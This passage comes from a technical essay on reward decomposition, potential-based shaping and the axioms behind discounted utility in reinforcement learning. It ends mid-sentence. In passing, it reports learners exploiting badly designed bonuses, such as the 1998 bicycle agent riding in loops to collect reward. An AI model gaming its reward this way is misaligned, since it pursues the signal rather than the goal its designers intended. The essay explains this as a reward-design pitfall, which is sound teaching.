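The four rewards and γ replace about a million utilities, and they also cover longer nights. Planning needs only one value for each combination of room and number of steps left.

The split also makes it possible to learn before the interaction ends. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Potential Model* that when a long task has only a final score, the score doesn't separate the useful steps from the rest. A failed attempt may have gone well until a late mistake, and a successful one may include a lot of wasted effort.

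Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the Bellman equation to learn from single steps. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate a fraction α of the way towards

r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

Suppose Q(kitchen, go) is 0.4. The robot goes through the door, receives a reward of 0, and has a current estimate of 2 for the workshop. With γ = ½ and α = 0.1, the target is 0 + ½·2 = 1, and the new estimate is 0.9·0.4 + 0.1·1 = 0.46, so the robot raises its estimate right after the move, without waiting until morning.

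But it could do this only because it already had a useful estimate for the workshop. Writing a goal as a sum of rewards doesn't guarantee that the early rewards are informative. In the tasks that Zhao and colleagues study, the reward is 0 at every step but the last, and the total is still a sum of rewards. A Q-learner that starts with all its estimates at 0 learns nothing from such a task until it first succeeds.

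### A split that always exists

A utility can also be split at the end of the history, by defining the reward for the latest step x after history h as the increment r(x; h) = u(h·x) − u(h). This makes the reward hypothesis trivially true if rewards may depend on the whole past. For example, if the utilities after zero, one, two and three steps are 0, 4, 1 and 6, the increments are 4, −3 and 5, which add up to 6. This works for any u that assigns values to unfinished histories, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once.

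But the increments don't simplify anything. Suppose all three steps were (workshop, stay). The same step would then earn 4, −3 and 5, so no function of the step alone can produce these rewards. Adding a discount factor doesn't help, since the reward would have to be 4, and 4 + 4γ = 1 gives a negative discount factor, γ = −0.75. Bowling and colleagues add that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer who supplies the reward, may be unable to compute increments that depend on the whole past. A table of these increments for nights of up to ten steps has 1,398,100 entries, more than the number of complete nights.

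An additive utility has increments too. For the rewards 2, 0 and 5, the utilities after each step are 0, 2, 2 and 6.05, so the increments are 2, 0 and 4.05. In general,

u(h·x) − u(h) = γᵏ·r(x),

where k is the number of steps in h. The additive decomposition therefore amounts to a claim that the past can affect a step's contribution only through its length. This fails for the owner who wants both rooms checked, since only the first look into the workshop counts.

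### The recursion with a running utility

Hibbard's agents, and those of Ring and Orseau, use a recursion that resembles the Bellman equation but allows the first term to depend on the whole past. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the value of a possible future history h, judged at time t, is

vₜ(h) = w(|h| − t)·u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(h·a),

vₜ(h·a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h·a)·vₜ(h·a·o).

Here |h| is the number of steps in h, ρ is the agent's probability for the next observation, and w is a weight that depends on how far ahead the step lies. The first term is the weighted running utility of the history so far, and the second is the highest expected value the agent can get by continuing from h.

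The usual weight is w(k) = γᵏ. If we divide vₜ(h) by its weight and write the result as V(h), we get

V(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | h·a)·V(h·a·o).

This is the Bellman equation with u(h) in place of the reward. Using u(h) takes a lot of computation, because two histories that end in the same room can have different running utilities from then on, and the calculation may need a separate value for each. One value per state is enough if the state summarises the past well enough for prediction and u uses only the latest step. Ring and Orseau give their reinforcement learner a utility function that meets the second condition, since it returns only the most recent reward.

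Their four agents differ only in u and w. The reinforcement learner gives a weight of 1 to every step up to m steps ahead and 0 to anything later. This window moves forward with the agent, so the agent can reverse its choice merely because time has passed. Suppose m = 1 and the agent can have a reward of 1 at the next step or a reward of 3 at the step after that. It prefers the 1, since the 3 is outside the window. One step later, if the choice is still open, both rewards are inside the window and it prefers the 3. With weights γᵏ, the agent compares γ with 3γ² at first and 1 with 3γ later, so its preference stays the same.

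### What can stand in for the rest

In u(x·h) = r(x) + γ·u(h), the second term contains the exact utility of a known continuation, while the corresponding term in the Bellman equation contains an expected utility under some policy. A program often can't calculate either, because it would have to plan all the way to the end. A chess program may instead look several moves ahead and score the resulting position, for example by counting pieces. It then uses that score as an estimate of the utility of the rest of the game.

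An error in the estimate matters less the more steps the agent plans before using it. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than d, and the agent plans n steps before using it. The value it calculates for each first action is then wrong by at most γⁿ·d, because taking averages and maxima can't enlarge an error and each step multiplies it by γ. In the example with rewards 2, 0 and 5, an agent that plans two steps and guesses 4 instead of 5 for the rest gets 2 + 0 + 0.81·4 = 5.24, which is 0.81 too low.

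By contrast, a bonus or penalty added to the reward becomes part of the goal, so planning further ahead doesn't dilute it, and even a perfect planner will act on it. Suppose the workshop's owner worries that the robot will be slow to use the door, and adds a bonus of 0.4 for each time it gets through. If γ = ½ and the night never ends, staying in the workshop is worth 2, but shuttling back and forth, starting from the workshop, is now worth about 2.08. The owner wanted the robot to use the door to get to work, but the bonus makes going back and forth worth more than staying there.

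In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Giving a bonus only once prevents this, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectories earn the most total reward. Repeated bonuses can also make it worthwhile to delay finishing the task.

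Zhao and colleagues distinguish progress, which is what the agent has already achieved, from a value function, which estimates the return still to come under some policy. A robot that has checked one of its two rooms and then burned out its motor has made half the progress its task requires but can make no more.

### Different rewards for the same goal

Some changes to the reward do not affect the goal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of returns stays the same. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the ranking if the interaction never ends, because every return rises by c/(1 − γ). But if the agent can influence when the interaction ends, a positive c favours longer episodes and a negative c shorter ones.

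In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of safe changes. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For each step from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Designers usually choose a Φ that is higher closer to the goal, so the agent earns something for approaching and pays for retreating. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

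[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

All the potentials between the first and last states cancel. For example, if the rewards are 2, 0 and 5 and the four states have potentials of 1, 4, 2 and 0, the additions are 0.9·4 − 1 = 2.6, 0.9·2 − 4 = −2.2 and 0.9·0 − 2 = −2. The agent then receives 4.6, −2.2 and 3, whose discounted sum is 4.6 − 1.98 + 2.43 = 5.05. This is the old return minus the starting potential of 1. The return also falls by exactly 1 on every other route from the same start to an ending with potential 0.

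The starting potential can't affect the choice of policy, since the agent acts only after the start. The best policy therefore stays the same if the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), doesn't affect the choice either. When the interaction never ends, this is true as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because the term shrinks to 0. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) also notes that shaping changes the optimal value Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: apart from rescaling, shaping terms of this form are the only additions based on single steps that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies whatever the environment and the original reward.

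When episodes end, potential-based shaping can change which ending the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent can finish at g₁ for a reward of 0 or at g₂ for a reward of 100. The potential Φ is 0 at the present state, 1,000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending, g₁, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 at whichever state the episode ends in. He had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the final step to 0, but this only moves the problem to the states just before the end.

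The increment split helps explain why the ending matters so much. If we let the potential depend on histories, set γ = 1 and choose Φ = u, the shaping reward is exactly the increment u(h·x) − u(h), and the potential at the end is the entire goal. A nonzero potential at a final state gives the agent a preference about where to finish, and a large enough one outweighs its original preference.

The γ in the shaping term also has to match the γ in the return. Zhao and colleagues deliberately break this match. They use a pretrained model to estimate how far an agent has progressed through a task, convert the estimate into a potential between 0 and 1, and add γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward. Then they discount by γρ instead of γ, where ρ is a number from 0 to 1. If ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, the potential k steps ahead keeps a weight of γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹, so the agent gets more reward for making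 progress early than late. In two simulated environments, this signal produced higher success rates than final outcomes alone in every configuration they compared. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover this method, so support for it has to come from experiments like these.

This is consistent with a theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which implies that preferences over all lotteries of histories determine the reward up to a positive scale factor. A shaped reward represents different preferences, since it can reverse the ranking of two histories that begin in different states. But a policy doesn't affect the starting state, so an owner who cares only about what the robot does from there can use either reward.

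### The same best policy, learned at a different speed

The most helpful potential would be the optimal value function itself. For the workshop's owner with γ = ½ and no last step, the workshop is worth 2. The kitchen's value v satisfies v = ½·(0.9·2 + 0.1·v), so it is about 0.95. Using these two values as the potential gives the following rewards:

| Step | Original reward | Average shaped reward |
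|---|---|---|
| (workshop, stay) | 1 | 0 |
| (workshop, go) | 1 | −0.47 |
| (kitchen, go) | 0 | 0 |
| (kitchen, stay) | 0 | −0.47 |

With the original rewards, an agent in the kitchen has to look at least one step ahead to see why it should leave, but with the shaped rewards it only has to pick the action with the highest average immediate reward. Anyone who could calculate this potential would already have solved the problem, so designers use rougher guesses.

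Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table of values, shaping with Φ is equivalent to leaving the reward alone and starting each estimate Q(s, a) at Φ(s) instead of 0. Bahrpeyma adds the condition that the agent's rule for choosing actions must not depend on a constant added to the values of all actions in a state. Φ therefore serves as the learner's first guess at the rest, which experience then corrects, though correcting a bad guess can take a long time.

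Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the one gap in a line of lava, while seeing only a small area around itself. It received a task reward only at the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest open path. Both leave the ranking of policies almost unchanged. The ranking could change slightly because the researchers don't set the potential to 0 when an episode runs out of time, but with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. The agent's partial view of the state doesn't matter here, because the cancellation happens along every trajectory.

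The shortest-path potential led to faster learning than no shaping. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed, but it more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training. Both potentials are 0 at endings and negative everywhere else, so a step into the lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, that step earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so stepping into the lava is never the best choice, but an agent that is still acting almost at random hasn't learned this yet.

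Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewards getting closer but does not penalize moving away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and yields a bonus of about 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever has a discounted value of about 2, while the task reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned to cross.

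## Preferences over sequences without chance: independence and stationarity

The additive decomposition relates the utilities of known histories, so we can first study it without gambles. Suppose a person ranks sequences of steps that are certain to happen. We want to know when some sum with one term per step reproduces that ranking.

A ranking contains less information than a utility derived from lotteries, because choices between guaranteed prizes reveal only their order (*Rational Decisions*, lecture slides from Kutztown University). For example, someone might rank two-day trips by multiplying the hours of sunshine on each day. The logarithm of that product is a sum of logarithms, and it puts the trips in the same order. We therefore have to ask whether any of the functions that match the ranking is a sum.

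### Independence between times

A set of times is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the ranking of any two sequences that differ only at those times doesn't depend on what they have in common at the other times. The Kutztown slides illustrate this with noise, cost and safety. One project disturbs 20,000 people and costs $4.6 billion, and another disturbs 70,000 and costs $4.2 billion. If both have the same death rate, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that rate is.

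Every sum has this property, because the terms for the shared times are equal and cancel. Some ordinary preferences don't have it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. The diner wants pizza on Tuesday after eating pasta on Monday, but may want pasta after eating pizza. No sum of a Monday value and a Tuesday value can fit both choices.

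The economist Gerard Debreu proved that independence is also sufficient, under some technical conditions. The theorem comes from Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960). If every set of times is preferentially independent of the others, there are functions V₁, …, Vₙ such that one sequence is at least as good as another exactly when its total

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

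is at least as high. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, sets out the conditions in a slightly more general form. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, so that tiny changes to a sequence never cause a jump in how good it is. The options at each time must form a connected set, which means a set without gaps, such as amounts of money. And at least three of the times must matter to the ranking.

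With only two times, independence and continuity don't guarantee that a sum can represent the ranking. Suppose the traveller values x hours of sunshine on one day and y on the next at x + y plus the smaller of the two. More sunshine on either day is better whatever the other day is like, so both days are independent. The trips (0, 2) and (1, ½) are equally good, with a value of 2, and so are (1, 4) and (2, 2), with a value of 6. If a sum represented the ranking, we could add these two equations and cancel the shared terms, and (0, 4) would have to be as good as (2, ½), but their values are 4 and 3. Rankings of two-part sequences therefore need an extra requirement, the Thomsen condition, which requires this kind of cancellation to always work. With three or more times, it follows from independence and continuity.

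The robot has only four possible steps, so its set of steps does not meet the requirement of being connected. Wakker notes that necessary and sufficient conditions are known for finite sets, but they form an infinite sequence of axioms, so there is no straightforward way to test them. Assuming continuity can also have empirical consequences. No observation could refute continuity by itself, but Wakker gives an example of data that are compatible with each axiom separately but not with all of them together.

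### The textbook theorem

Debreu's functions V₁, V₂ and V₃ can be completely unrelated. A discounted sum of rewards needs each one to be γ times the one before. The usual way to get this is to assume *stationarity*: for every step x and all continuations h and h′,

x·h ≽ x·h′ exactly when h ≽ h′.

Stationarity means that if two sequences share a first step, we can remove it and move everything else one step earlier without changing how the sequences rank. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. Under stationarity, this person also prefers one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

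Many AI students learn that stationarity alone determines the form of the utility function. *Markov Decision Processes*, Russell and Song's lecture slides for a Berkeley course, states as a theorem that if preferences are stationary, "there is only one way to define utilities", as a discounted sum with γ between 0 and 1. Slides from the University of Washington and from Kutztown state the same theorem but count two ways, because they list the undiscounted sum separately.

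As stated, the theorem is false. Consider a utility of the affine form u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x)·u(h), in which each step has its own positive multiplier as well as its own reward:

| Step | Reward r | Multiplier m |
|---|---|---|
| spend | 1 | 0.2 |
| save | 0 | 0.9 |
| harvest | 3 | 1 |
| blank | 0 | 1 |

These preferences are stationary. Putting the same step before two continuations multiplies both utilities by the same positive number and adds the same reward, so their order can't change. Now compare spending with saving before two different endings:

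| | then blank | then harvest |
|---|---|---|
| spend | 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 |
| save | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |

Spending is better than saving if nothing follows, but worse if a harvest follows. In a discounted sum, the two sequences in each column share the term for their ending, so the first column requires r(spend) > r(save) and the second requires the opposite. Relabelling the utilities doesn't remove the contradiction, because it depends only on their order. The example also applies to the endless sequences in the slides, since adding blank steps to the end of all four sequences changes none of the numbers.

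Stationarity is about shared beginnings, and a sum also needs something to be true of shared endings.

### What Koopmans proved

The textbook theorem descends from more careful work by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he asked what a few simple postulates imply about rankings of endless consumption programmes. They include continuity, stationarity, and sensitivity, which requires that first-period consumption sometimes affects the ranking. Another is that the ranking of first-period options doesn't depend on what comes later, and that the ranking of what comes later doesn't depend on the first period.

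These postulates don't lead to a sum. They lead to a recursion, which Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, write as

u(x·h) = V(x, u(h)),

where V increases with u(h). The reason is simple. If two continuations are equally good, they are still equally good after the same first step. The utility of the whole can therefore depend on the continuation only through the continuation's utility. Nothing in this argument says how V combines its two inputs. The discounted sum is the special case V(x, u) = r(x) + γ·u.

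Koopmans's postulates do exclude the spend/save example, in which the ranking of the first steps depends on what follows. But a milder version survives. Let each step be an amount of 0, 1 or 2, and let u(c·h) = c + m(c)·u(h), with multipliers of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. Receiving 2 forever is worth 4, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and no sequence is worth more. In this range a larger amount always makes a sequence better, whatever follows it. Yet the best way to begin still depends on the ending:

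| First two amounts | then 0 forever | then 2 forever |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 |
| 1, 1 | 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7 | 1 + 0.7 × (1 + 0.7 × 4) = 3.66 |

Someone with these preferences becomes more impatient after consuming more. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, builds a model of economic growth on such preferences and remarks that it seems as reasonable for impatience to rise with consumption as to fall.

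To get a sum, Koopmans added a further condition in a later section of the paper. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' Constant Discounting for Intertemporal Choice*, call it initial-tradeoff independence: for all steps a, b, c and d and all continuations h and h′,

a·b·h ≽ c·d·h exactly when a·b·h′ ≽ c·d·h′.

This condition means that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what happens after tomorrow. The table of amounts violates it.

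If the first two periods are independent of the rest, stationarity makes the second and third independent too, then the third and fourth, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, every set of periods is independent, and Debreu's theorem gives a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + … that represents the ranking. With the first period fixed, V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + … represents the ranking of what follows, and by stationarity so does V₁(x₂) + V₂(x₃) + …. Two sums that represent the same ranking can differ only by constants and one common positive factor, γ. So V₂ is γ·V₁ plus a constant, V₃ is γ·V₂ plus a constant, and so on, which makes the ranking that of a discounted sum. For infinite sequences, γ must also be below 1 to keep the total finite.

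According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, Koopmans never stated which programmes the ranking covers, and his axioms unexpectedly forced utility to be bounded. They fix these problems by requiring that every programme be exactly as good as some constant one and that a sufficiently remote future have little effect on preferences. With these conditions added, the discounted sum holds for any utility function, and the ranking determines γ uniquely.

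There are also moral reasons to doubt the added condition. In *Sustainable Recursive Social Welfare Functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009) apply it to generations instead of days, call it "Independent Present", and quote a description of it as "surely not innocent". They want a ranking that never counts it as a loss when a generation makes a sacrifice that benefits all later generations and still remains better off than they are. Their solution counts the present generation only if it is worse off than the future. In one version, the total is then the average of the present generation's well-being and the value of the future, and otherwise it is the value of the future alone.

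Suppose the first two generations can have either 8 and 0 or 1 and 12. If every later generation has 20, the two options have values of 9 and 8.5, so the first ranks higher. If every later generation has 4, the values are 2 and 2.5, so the second ranks higher. The ranking is stationary and has an understandable moral purpose, but it isn't a discounted sum. Asheim and colleagues show that no ranking can satisfy both Independent Present and their equity condition along with the other conditions in their framework. Someone who cares about that kind of fairness therefore has a reason to reject the discounted sum.

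### Plans that are still preferred later

Stationarity is a condition on how an agent ranks sequences at a single point in time. It is easy to confuse with *time consistency*, which relates the agent's preferences at different times and means that the agent still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out.

Suppose an agent divides each reward by 1 plus its delay. It prefers a reward of 10 now to 15 one step later, because 10 is more than 15/2 = 7.5. When the same two rewards are five and six steps away, they are worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and 15/7 ≈ 2.14, so the agent plans to wait for the 15, but five steps later it takes the 10 instead. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people similarly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse this preference 30 days later, when the $100 is available immediately.

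One fixed utility u over complete histories can't produce this reversal. The options are a complete history with 10 at step five and one with 15 at step six, and u assigns each a single number. At step five the agent is choosing between the same two histories, and their numbers haven't changed. The same holds when chance is involved, because the expected utility of a plan is an average over the situations it may lead to. If another action were better in one of those situations, a plan that included that action would have been better from the start.

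The agent that changes its mind uses a new utility function at every step, because it measures delay from the current step. If it always measured delay from the start, the rewards would still be worth 1.67 and 2.14 at step five, and the agent would wait as planned.

Lattimore and Hutter turn this into a general result. Let wₖ(t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

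wₖ(t) = αₖ·w₁(t) for all t ≥ k.

The condition is sufficient because rescaling all the weights can't change a choice. It is necessary because an environment may offer a choice between a reward at one time and a reward at another. The ratio of the two weights determines which pairs of rewards the agent finds equally good, so changing the ratio reverses some choice.

If the weights depend only on delay, they must be geometric for the agent's plans to stay the same over time, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. After one step, rewards that were at delays 1, 2, 3, … are at delays 0, 1, 2, …, and their new weights must be in the same proportions as their old ones. Each weight is therefore the same fraction γ of the one before. For the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … the fractions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, so the agent's plans can change.

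Inconsistency can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on while it waits. An agent with a moving window like that of Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner, covering only the present step and the next, always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, the agent compares discounted values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, and collects 3/4 after waiting twice. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same defect in principle, but Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in the weights, cause only small losses.

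Some non-geometric weights are also consistent. An agent that gives every reward up to step m a weight of 1, and every later reward a weight of 0, never changes its plan. But its preferences aren't stationary, because putting a shared step in front of two sequences can push a reward past step m, where it no longer counts.

Halevy (2015) explains how the two properties are related by adding a third, time invariance, which means that preferences depend on how far away things are and not on the date. Any two of the three properties imply the remaining one. Three people show how they come apart:

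| Person | Stationary | Time-consistent | Time-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants wine on their birthday and water on all other days | no | yes | no |
| uses γ = 0.9 on Monday and γ = 0.5 from Tuesday | yes | no | no |
| divides each reward by 1 plus its delay | no | no | yes |

A person who wants wine on their birthday never disagrees with their past self about what to drink that day, so their preferences are time consistent. They are not stationary, because moving everything one day earlier puts the wine on the wrong date. Schwarz uses a similar wine example to argue that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. Millner and Heal (2018) warn that some economists have used "time consistency" to mean the stronger requirement of stationarity and time invariance together.

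This weakens a common argument for discounted rewards, that any other way of valuing the future leads an agent to abandon its plans. The argument works for agents whose weights depend only on delay. But an agent with one fixed utility over complete histories is time-consistent whatever that utility is, including the diner who dislikes repeats, so the case for a discounted sum has to rest on stationarity and independence themselves.

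### Sequences that cannot happen

Debreu and Koopmans assume that any step can follow any other, which is usually false in a decision process. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build trajectories from transitions, and each transition has to begin in the state where the last one ended. If the robot stays in the kitchen, its next observation can't be of the workshop. We could still ask the owner to rank nights that include impossible steps like this, but it isn't clear what the answers would mean.

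A sum of rewards can fit the utilities when some combinations of steps are missing, even if the full set would rule it out. Suppose spending and saving lead to different states, and a harvest with savings is a different step from a harvest without them. The two harvest sequences then no longer share an ending. Without discounting, rewards of 1 for spending, 0 for saving, 2.7 for a harvest with savings, 0.6 for a harvest without savings and 0 for blanks reproduce all four utilities in the spend/save table.

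Missing combinations can also make independence too weak to guarantee that a sum represents the preferences. Suppose a two-step history begins with a, b or c and ends with p, q or r, but only six of the nine combinations can occur: a·p, a·r, b·q, b·r, c·p and c·q. Any two endings can be compared after only one beginning, and any two beginnings before only one ending, so every ranking of the six satisfies independence. Now suppose someone prefers a·p to b·q, b·r to c·p, and c·q to a·r. If a sum represented these preferences, we could add the three inequalities. Each side would then contain the values of a, b, c, p, q and r exactly once, so their total would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

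Mathematicians have extended the theorems to some incomplete sets. *From Local to Global Additive Representation* (Chateauneuf and Wakker, 1993) covers open connected subsets of the full set of combinations. *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations* (Qin and Rommeswinkel, 2017) allows each term to depend on two neighbouring periods, as in f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃). A reward for moving from one state to the next has this form, and so do the preferences of the diner, who needs to remember only last night's dinner.

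Their theorem requires the past and future to be independent once the present is fixed, and the scale of value to be the same for every present. Without the second condition, the utility could be (f(x₁) + g(x₃))·k(x₂). This is a sum for each fixed x₂ but generally not overall, because k(x₂) multiplies the values of both the past and the future. Both extensions still assume options without gaps, so neither covers a robot with two rooms and two actions.

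## Preferences under uncertainty: the axioms behind the reward sum

Debreu's theorem requires options that vary continuously, which a robot with two rooms and two actions doesn't have. But we can also ask the robot's owner to choose between gambles, whose probabilities do vary continuously. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets us construct u(h) from these choices, however few nights there are. Further conditions on how the past may affect the choices bring the structure of u progressively closer to that of a reward sum.

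### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one condition to the four axioms, which they call *memorylessness*. For every step x and all lotteries A and B over what may follow it,

x·A ≽ x·B exactly when A ≽ B,

where x·A is the lottery A with x put in front of every history. Stationarity is the special case in which A and B are known histories.

Extending the condition to lotteries makes it much stronger. For known histories, Koopmans could derive only the recursion u(x·h) = V(x, u(h)), where V increases with u(h) and can otherwise have almost any shape. Suppose that for some step x, V is the square root of u(h). A continuation with utility 4 is worse than a 50/50 gamble between continuations with utilities 0 and 9, which has an expected utility of 4.5. With x in front, the sure continuation is worth 2 and the gamble is worth ½·0 + ½·3 = 1.5, so the ranking reverses. Memorylessness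 rules this out, along with every other V that isn't a straight line in u(h).

The resulting theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if they have an expected utility of the affine form

u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x)·u(h), with u(ε) = 0 and m(x) > 0.

To prove it, fix a step x and write v(h) for u(x·h). Both u and v rank lotteries over continuations by expected value, and by memorylessness they rank them alike. Now take a good continuation g and a bad one b, with u(g) > u(b). By continuity, any h between them is exactly as good as a gamble that gives g with some probability c and b otherwise. The same c must work for both functions:

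u(h) = c·u(g) + (1 − c)·u(b),

v(h) = c·v(g) + (1 − c)·v(b).

If we solve the first equation for c and substitute it into the second, v(h) becomes a constant plus m(x)·u(h), where

m(x) = [u(x·g) − u(x·b)] / [u(g) − u(b)].

This is positive because g is still better than b after x. Setting h = ε shows that the constant is u(x), the utility of the one-step history, which we call r(x). If h is better than g or worse than b, the same argument works with g or b as the middle option. If all continuations are equally good, any multiplier works. Conversely, multiplying expected utilities by a positive number and adding a constant can't change their order, so every affine utility is memoryless.

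The multiplier m(x) measures how much a step x stretches or shrinks the differences in value between possible futures. If future g is 10 better than future b on their own and 5 better after x, then m(x) is ½. A robot with four possible steps needs eight numbers, a reward and a multiplier for each step.

An agent with such preferences can ignore its past when comparing continuations. If a continuation h follows a history k, the total utility is u(k) plus the product of the multipliers along k times u(h). That product is positive, so the best continuation is the one with the highest expected u(h), whatever k was. If the world is also Markov and every policy has a well-defined expected utility, some best policy depends only on the current state.

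We can also read a multiplier below 1 as the probability that the interaction continues. If the interaction continues after x with probability m(x) and stops otherwise, an agent that adds up rewards expects a total of r(x) + m(x)·u(h). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this to reproduce an ordinary discount factor in a theory that has none.

A multiplier of 0 would describe a step after which nothing matters, such as the end of a game. Memorylessness as stated above excludes this case, because all continuations would become equally good instead of keeping their ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) therefore relaxes the condition so that each step must either preserve the ranking of all lotteries or make them all equally good.

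### Additivity and path-obliviousness

The affine form is still more general than a sum of rewards. To get a sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Let j and k be two pasts that end in the same state, let A and B be lotteries over what follows, and let C and D be any other lotteries. Then

p(j·A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(j·B) + (1 − p)D

exactly when the same comparison holds with k in place of j.

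They admit that this is hard to interpret. It is easier to interpret when A is better than B and D is better than C. Choosing between the two gambles then means weighing a gain on one branch against a loss on the other, so the choice depends on how much better A is than B. Memorylessness requires only that changing the past preserve the direction of a preference, while additivity requires that it also preserve the strength.

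The proof that every multiplier is now 1 starts from a triviality. An even chance of h and the empty history is as good as itself, in whichever order we write it:

½h + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½h.

Additivity lets us put x in front of the first history on each side:

½(x·h) + ½ε ~ ½x + ½h.

We take expected utilities, double them and use u(ε) = 0 to get u(x·h) = u(x) + u(h). Since u(x) is r(x), the utility of a history is a plain sum of its rewards.

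If utility is additive, joining the better of two beginnings to the better of two continuations always gives the better whole. Memorylessness doesn't guarantee this, which is why spending could be better than saving when nothing followed but worse when a harvest did.

Additivity also means the owner has to answer fewer strange questions, because they only need to rank nights that begin where the robot really begins. Those rankings determine the rest. If a piece of history h starts halfway through the night, its utility is u(k·h) − u(k), where k is any history that leads to that point.

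An even stronger axiom, *path-obliviousness*, is meant for goals that concern only where things end up. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's examples are chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, as opposed to gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where judges score how the athlete performs. Take a comparison between gambles, and replace a pair of lotteries in it with others that lead to the same final states with the same probabilities. Under path-obliviousness, the answer stays the same even if the new lotteries start elsewhere and take different routes. The utility is then

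u(h) = φ(last state) − φ(first state)

for some function φ, which they call a potential.

The proof starts from the fact that path-obliviousness implies additivity, so utilities add up along a route. Path-obliviousness also makes any two routes with the same start and end equally good. We can pick a starting state from which the agent can reach every other state, give it a potential of 0, and let φ(s) be the utility of any route from there to s. Continuing from s to s′ changes the total from φ(s) to φ(s′), so that part of the route has utility φ(s′) − φ(s).

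Every round trip is therefore worth 0. The owner who counts the robot's steps in the workshop isn't path-oblivious, because staying in the workshop for a step is a round trip that this owner values. The shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell do have this form when γ is 1. Adding them to a reward adds a second goal that depends only on where the path starts and ends.

### Good-good or bad-bad

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh credit a 1976 work by Meyer with an easier way to check for additivity. Suppose a traveller on a two-week holiday can choose between two gambles on the weather. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both weeks are sunny or both are rainy. In the second, exactly one week is sunny, and the coin decides which. Each week has an even chance of sun either way, so a traveller who adds up the value of the weeks must be indifferent between the gambles.

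In general, let j and k be two beginnings that end in the same state, and let h and h′ be two continuations. The condition is

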